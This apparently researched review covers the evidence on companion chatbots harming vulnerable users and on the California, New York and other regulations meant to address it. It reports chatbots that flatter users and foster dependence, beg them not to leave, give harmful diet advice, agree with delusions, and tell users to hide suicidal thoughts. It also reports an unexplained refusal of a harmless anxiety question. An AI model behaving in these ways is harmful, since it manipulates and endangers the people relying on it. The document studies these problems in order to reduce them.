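*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems. Nearly all came from a recruitment platform that admitted only people who had already had a bad psychological experience with AI. The survey therefore shows what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

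About 70% of the experiences involved ChatGPT, and more than half involved seeking advice. Half of the participants' accounts described some interference with daily life. The effects lasted a few days in 34% of cases, a few weeks in 28%, and up to a year or more in 8%.

Some of the harm came from the chatbot's suggestions. One person with an eating disorder received potentially harmful diet plans. Another, who had been diagnosed with mild schizophrenia, mentioned hearing noises at home. The chatbot suggested that the illness might be the cause, and the person began to distrust their own senses. Treating an ordinary worry as a symptom can be dangerous, as can agreeing with a delusion.

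Refusing to help could also do harm. One participant asked how to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the chatbot declined without properly explaining why.

Chandra and colleagues combined some of the answers into fictional cases to show how much a chatbot's effect depends on the person. In one, a restless man who is otherwise coping receives a harmful suggestion and trusts the chatbot less. In another, the chatbot tells a woman struggling with her body image to "regain discipline", and she comes to physical harm.

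### Adolescents, depression and anxiety

The best evidence on whether distress leads to dependence comes from Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*. They surveyed 3,843 Chinese children and adolescents, with an average age of 13, in spring 2022 and again that autumn. Students who were one standard deviation more depressed in spring scored about 0.10 standard deviations higher for AI dependence in autumn, after adjusting for their dependence in spring. The figure for anxiety was 0.08.

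Dependence in spring did not significantly predict depression or anxiety in autumn. The estimated effect was 0.018 in both cases, and the margin of error allows for up to about 0.045. Any average harm over those months was therefore probably small, though a few students could still have been badly affected. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, which surveyed students three times, also found no direct effect of dependence on later anxiety.

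Dependence on AI seems to be related to why people use it. Huang and colleagues found that distressed students were more inclined to use AI for escape or company, and that these motives predicted later dependence, while using it for entertainment or information did not.

The study counted voice assistants and robots as AI, and few of these students can have used anything like a modern companion in 2022. Its threshold for dependence was also low, since a student who agreed with one of the five statements and disagreed with the rest would count as dependent. The reported percentages, which rose from 17% to 24%, therefore shouldn't be read as rates of serious problems.

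Less evidence exists on depression among people who use chatbots for companionship, and most of it comes from one-time surveys. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using AI for company but not with using it to learn. Depressed people may also have more to gain. In the Replika survey, 23% of the students who credited the app with preventing suicide reported feeling depressed, compared with 6% of the others. That difference is partly unavoidable, since people who have never been suicidal can't report that a chatbot saved them.

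The argument that adolescents are at special risk rests largely on research on their development. Nagata and colleagues note that the parts of the adolescent brain that regulate emotion and impulses are still maturing, while feelings are already intense. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much more harm the same chatbot does to a 14-year-old than to an adult. Almost all trials of companion chatbots have enrolled only adults.

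### People who are lonely or have few friends

Lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots, so it is more useful to compare users who have many friends with users who have few. The surveys give conflicting results on how these two groups differ.

Stanford researchers found lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study that linked AI companion use to higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest people.

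*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* suggests one way to reconcile these results. Among older people in Guangzhou, those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger among people with fewer human connections. But users who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. Isolated people may therefore benefit most from occasional use, but also be harmed most if they become dependent. This was a single survey of volunteers, however, and loneliness could equally have caused the dependence.

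### People prone to psychosis

People at risk of psychosis may suffer the most serious harm, but the evidence about them is especially limited. Only seven of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed focused on psychosis, and these were mostly theoretical. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a case-based review, includes among its cases a survey of 1,004 students that mainly concerned depression and an article proposing a theory.

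The most informative survey that Nagata and colleagues describe covered 1,003 young adults. Those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. For example, if 10% of the others were intensive users, more than 18% of the higher-risk group would be. The higher-risk group was also more likely to have conversations with AI that involved paranoid or grandiose ideas.

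This suggests that the people most likely to be harmed by a chatbot's agreement are also more exposed to it. It doesn't show that chatbots cause psychosis, since the illness may come first. But even a small increase in the risk of psychosis would matter, since people can lose their job, home or life because of it.

### People anxious about attachment

People with anxious attachment constantly worry that those they love will leave, and seek frequent reassurance. A chatbot that always answers could be unusually appealing to them. De Freitas suggests that it could also make their anxiety worse when an update changes its personality or it suddenly responds badly in a crisis.

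This argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. Nagata and colleagues report that insecure attachment, a broader category, is associated with problematic AI use among adolescents. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found more dependence on AI among adolescents who had experienced emotional abuse, and anxiety accounted for a small part of the link. But the researchers measured everything only once and didn't measure attachment style.

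A trial could test whether anxiously attached people need special protection by measuring participants' attachment style, then randomly assigning them a warm or a cold chatbot. If warmth increased dependence mainly among the anxiously attached, that would be much better evidence that they do.

### When people at risk have few alternatives

Barring vulnerable people from companion chatbots could harm them, because those at greatest risk may also have the fewest alternatives. Maples and colleagues cite an estimate that two-thirds of people with a known mental disorder never seek professional help, partly because of stigma, discrimination and neglect. Most of the Replika users they surveyed earned less than $40,000 a year, and many probably could not have afforded regular therapy.

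Suppose 100 depressed people with nobody else to talk to use a companion chatbot, and it helps 30 of them and harms five. A ban would protect the five but take that help away from the 30. It might be justified if the harm were a suicide attempt and the benefit a slightly better evening. But if the chatbot was keeping even a few of the 30 alive, a ban could lead to deaths. Nobody yet has reliable figures for how many such people chatbots help or harm.

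Still, a lack of alternatives doesn't make a chatbot safe. Someone with no close friends has nobody to notice when the chatbot gives dangerous advice, and may find it harder to leave. The lack of alternatives is also a much weaker objection to rules that change how a chatbot behaves than to rules that take it away; a lonely widower, for instance, loses little if his chatbot stops begging him to stay.

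Age limits are harder to judge because they may protect many teenagers who have friends and supportive parents, but may also take a chatbot away from a boy who is mistreated at home and can't confide in his family. He would be better off with a teacher or relative he could trust, but an age limit doesn't provide one.

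## What reduces these harms, and at what cost?

A company can make a chatbot safer by changing how it talks, responding when a user is in danger, or limiting who can use it and for how long. The best evidence is for changing how a chatbot talks, because researchers have randomly assigned people to different versions. Far less research has tested alerts, break reminders or age limits on real users.

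### A less clingy and less agreeable chatbot

Making chatbots less relationship-seeking would probably reduce dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot led to one extra case of apparent dependency for every 23 people, compared with a cold one. At that rate, giving a million users a colder companion instead of a warm one would prevent about 43,000 cases. The main drawback seems to be that people would enjoy the chatbot less, since they found the warm versions more engaging, though they were no better off emotionally.

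Reducing sycophancy should help with bad advice and damaged relationships. In the experiments described earlier, less sycophantic chatbots left people slightly more satisfied with human company and more willing to apologise after a quarrel. Researchers built those chatbots for the experiments, and it is less certain that making a commercial chatbot less flattering would reduce harm to its users.

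If only one company makes its chatbot less sycophantic, it may lose customers, since more than half of the participants in one study preferred a sycophantic chatbot to two alternatives. A rule that applied to every company would reduce that risk.

Telling a chatbot to be less friendly may not be enough. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not talk romantically with users under 18, make them emotionally dependent on it or suggest to them that it has feelings. But when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested the teen mode, ChatGPT still talked like a friend to testers who treated it like a person. Developers could instead set a model's warmth internally. Kirk and colleagues did this, and simulated users could hardly undo it.

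### Break reminders and time limits

Break reminders are meant to stop chatbots from taking up time people would otherwise spend with others. They could also interrupt very long conversations, in which a chatbot's safeguards may weaken. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

Few people are likely to see such a reminder. Adults who use AI socially average about 47 minutes a day, and a girl who chats for two hours every night would never reach the threshold. The reminder must also say that the chatbot isn't human, which most users already know. There is little direct evidence on whether people stop chatting when they see the reminder.

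A fixed limit is harder to ignore. From July 2027, California will limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. The best evidence for this approach is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI for two weeks socialised more. But the participants were adults who had agreed to give up all AI use, so a two-hour limit could affect teenagers very differently.

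The California limit also covers only one company's chatbots, so a teenager who runs out of time can switch to another company's app. Unless the company makes an exception, the limit could cut off a boy who has just begun to say he wants to die.

### Crisis referrals

A referral can help only if the chatbot recognises that someone needs it. After OpenAI launched the teen mode, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the Youth AI Safety Institute thought it should have made.

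A referral can also feel like a rejection. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who said that when you show strong emotion to an AI and are turned away, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people." This is one person's account. The danger is probably greatest for someone who confides only in the chatbot. The researchers also note that users share ways of getting around safety restrictions, so a chatbot that refuses too abruptly may lead people to hide their distress from it.

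Continuing the conversation as if nothing had happened would be dangerous too. The chatbot might do better to refuse anything harmful, stay kind, ask directly about suicide and help the user contact a particular person.

Researchers could randomly assign users who mention suicidal thoughts to receive either this or a standard referral, then ask a day later whether they had spoken to anyone. This trial would be easier to justify than one that withholds help, because both groups would receive a response that clinicians accept.

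### Alerts to parents

A parent who receives an alert can do things that a chatbot can't, such as sit with a child or take them to hospital. OpenAI offers alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's. The Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts from its new test accounts, but received some from accounts that had been used to discuss sensitive topics for weeks. It concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

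OpenAI, however, told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The article also notes that Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, receives funding from OpenAI.

The older accounts may have had a longer history of sensitive conversations and more time for the controls to start working, so the published results fit either explanation. Testers could test this by linking new accounts to a parent, using them only for homework for a month, and then sending an alarming message. If an alert arrived, OpenAI's explanation would look more likely. Either way, a parent who links an account today may not get immediate protection.

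Alerts also have drawbacks when they work. A girl who knows that an alert may go to her mother might stop telling the chatbot how she feels, or open an account with an adult's age. In a violent home, an alert could put her in danger. If false alarms are common, parents may start to ignore real ones too.

Adults could choose a trusted contact in advance, such as a sister or a friend, to be alerted. This might have helped the 29-year-old woman whose parents learned only after her death that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. It would respect adults' choices better than an alert they hadn't agreed to, but it wouldn't protect people who have nobody to name.

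### Keeping children out

Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over harm to children, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed their access by late November.

A child who can't have such conversations can't be drawn into a romance or encouraged to self-harm through them. But some who lost access were very distressed, and they may have moved to an app with weaker protections. We don't know whether the ban left teenagers better off overall.

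The ban is also voluntary. State attorneys general have warned that Character.AI's restrictions are incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the new owner is committed to maintaining its safety standards.

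Any age limit depends on knowing who is a child. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as what they talk about and when they are active. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the company admits its automated systems make mistakes.

In repeated tests over many days, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

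A system that is better at finding teenagers may also flag more adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and a system flags 90% of them but also 5% of the adults. It would place 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teen mode, so a third of the people there would be adults. Adults wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen mode can verify their age to leave it, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

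### What age checks cost in privacy

How much privacy people lose to age checks depends on the method. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the methods that California proposes to accept. A company could estimate a user's age from their face, check a government ID, or use cryptography to confirm that the user is an adult without learning anything else about them. Asking users for their age would not be enough.

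California plans a less intrusive age check for chatbots that people use through an app. The phone's operating system will record the user's age when they set up an account and send the app only their age group, which is one of four. This won't always work for people who use a chatbot through a web browser.

Identity checks are especially sensitive for companion chatbots because they can link a real name to intimate conversations. A company's promise to protect those conversations may also not outlast the company. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) says that 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to sell the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. About a tenth of these accounts belonged to minors, and the final sale reportedly excludes minors' accounts.

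### California's two laws

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots. The first, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how a company markets it, Eichen and Leong think it probably also covers some general-purpose assistants.

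The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may still be unsure which products the law covers.

The second law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 along with other bills on children's internet use, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the full text.

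| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | July 2027 |
| Who is protected | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Users under 18 |
| Age checks | None required | Companies must determine users' ages or give everyone the child protections |
| Time | Break reminder every three hours for minors | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a linked parent changes the limits |
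| Suicide risk | Referral to a crisis service | If the threat is imminent, an alert to a linked parent or a direct connection to a crisis line |
| Sex and romance | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and telling minors to have sex | Reasonable measures against obscene material and expressions of romantic interest |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents |

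Adam's Law covers much of the behaviour that makes chatbots hard to leave. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it has feelings or understands them in a special way, flattering them excessively, or discouraging them from taking breaks. The chatbot also must not ask for purchases to keep the relationship going, or discourage a child from telling an adult about a danger.

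Companies also can't target advertisements using what a child confides to a chatbot. But a company could take the "reasonable measures" the law requires and still have a chatbot that sometimes fails.

The law also requires a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, with looser rules for those aged 16 and 17. This may do little to prevent attachment, since Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference to most outcomes. Forgetting everything could be dangerous, because a boy's question on Friday may be alarming only in light of what he said on Monday. The law allows for this by letting companies keep information they need for a child's safety.

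Another provision requires a company to tell a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. The company must also keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Parents would then be less likely to discover the conversations by chance, and researchers might eventually have better evidence about what caused the harm.

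Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and removes the earlier law's special rules for minors, but most of its own duties start six months later. As written, it seems to leave children without the old break reminders or the new time limits for the first half of 2027. The requirement to refer suicidal users to help stays in force during those months.

It is too early to know whether either law reduces harm. From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but that number will be hard to interpret because a low figure could mean either that few users were in crisis or that the chatbot failed to detect them. Adam's Law also requires independent audits, which can show whether companies follow the rules but not whether children are safer. The state attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits from 2028.

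### Rules elsewhere

New York's law, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, has applied since November 2025 and protects adults as well as children. Companies must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and remind users at least every three hours during a conversation that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

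Colorado's 2026 law goes further than California's on age. Eichen and Leong report that it requires age estimation for every publicly available conversational AI service.

The effect of these laws depends heavily on which products they cover. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped negotiate Adam's Law, which could become a national standard.

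The GUARD Act, as senators introduced it in October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into seven companies to gather information, without accusing any of them of breaking the law.

Lawsuits can also lead to new safeguards. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states now suing OpenAI may hope for a similar result.

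China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for human-like AI in December 2025. Its draft would have required services to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. A trained person might respond better than a chatbot, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would need a very large staff. Users would also lose the privacy that makes some of them willing to talk.

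The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither rule is specifically about companions, and an attached user who already knows her companion is an AI gains little from being told. Italy relied on data protection law for its €5 million fine against Replika's maker, described earlier.

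Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that users create and share with each other, but lawmakers didn't write it for private conversations between one person and a chatbot. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children, using age checks where necessary. The regulator had sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies in October 2025, asking how they protect children.

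### When a companion changes or disappears

Safety measures can hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, amid pressure from regulators and without warning users. People attached to GPT-4o felt much the same loss after an ordinary product upgrade in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew the older model. Some mourned it as a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

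*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which companies changed, restricted or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship. Half of the changes were at least partly for safety or to comply with laws or other companies' rules. In 20 cases, the company gave users no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations.

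The researchers then examined about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities affected by 19 of these changes. They used software to look for signs of distress from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. To allow for wider trends, they also used posts from communities about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

| Type of distress in posts | Estimated immediate rise in odds | 95% range |
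|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |

These increases are modest. If 20 in every 1,000 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 22 would do so afterwards. The range for suicidal thoughts also includes a small decrease. The increase in stress seemed to fade over time, and at the estimated rate it would disappear after about 15 days.

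The figures also count posts rather than people. Someone who rarely posts may start when a company removes their companion, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody's mental health gets worse. The software may also misclassify talk of a companion's "death" as suicidal thoughts. Apart from complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only changes that had provoked complaints, so routine updates probably cause less distress.

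Still, users seemed to react more strongly when they lost something their relationship depended on, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. After those changes, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 46% more than after other changes. When a company offered no practical help, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose by about 49% more than when it did. Both estimates are very uncertain because they come from comparing only 19 events.

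Companies can probably make these changes less painful. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended, especially among those who were more attached. Their own analysis found no clear immediate benefit from good communication, perhaps because it covered too few events. Companies could also let users export their conversations, say goodbye or keep an older version for a while. For example, when Inflection shifted its focus to business customers, it let users of its chatbot Pi save their conversation history.

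How quickly a company should change a chatbot depends on the danger. If the chatbot encourages self-harm, people could die if the company leaves it unchanged for another month to spare users' feelings. If it is too affectionate, the company could give new users a less affectionate version immediately and warn existing users before gradually changing theirs.

### What adults would give up

Rules that protect children can restrict adults too. Under Adam's Law, a company that doesn't check ages must apply the child protections to everyone. A woman who considers a chatbot her husband could then use it for only two hours a day, and it could no longer say it loves her. If the company does check ages, she can avoid these limits, but she may have to show a stranger her face or passport.

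Adults may reasonably choose a companion that carries some risk of dependence, as they may choose to drink or gamble. A company could respect that choice by making the default a version that does less to encourage emotional bonds, and letting adults switch to a warmer one after a clear warning. This would probably protect people who gradually become attached to an assistant they first used for work. It would do less for lonely people who set out to find a devoted companion, and some of them may be at greater risk.

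Other protections take little from anyone. A company can stop its chatbot from begging users not to cancel, presenting an invented address as real, or telling users to hide suicidal thoughts from their family. Nobody needs these behaviours, and removing them for every user doesn't require asking anyone's age.
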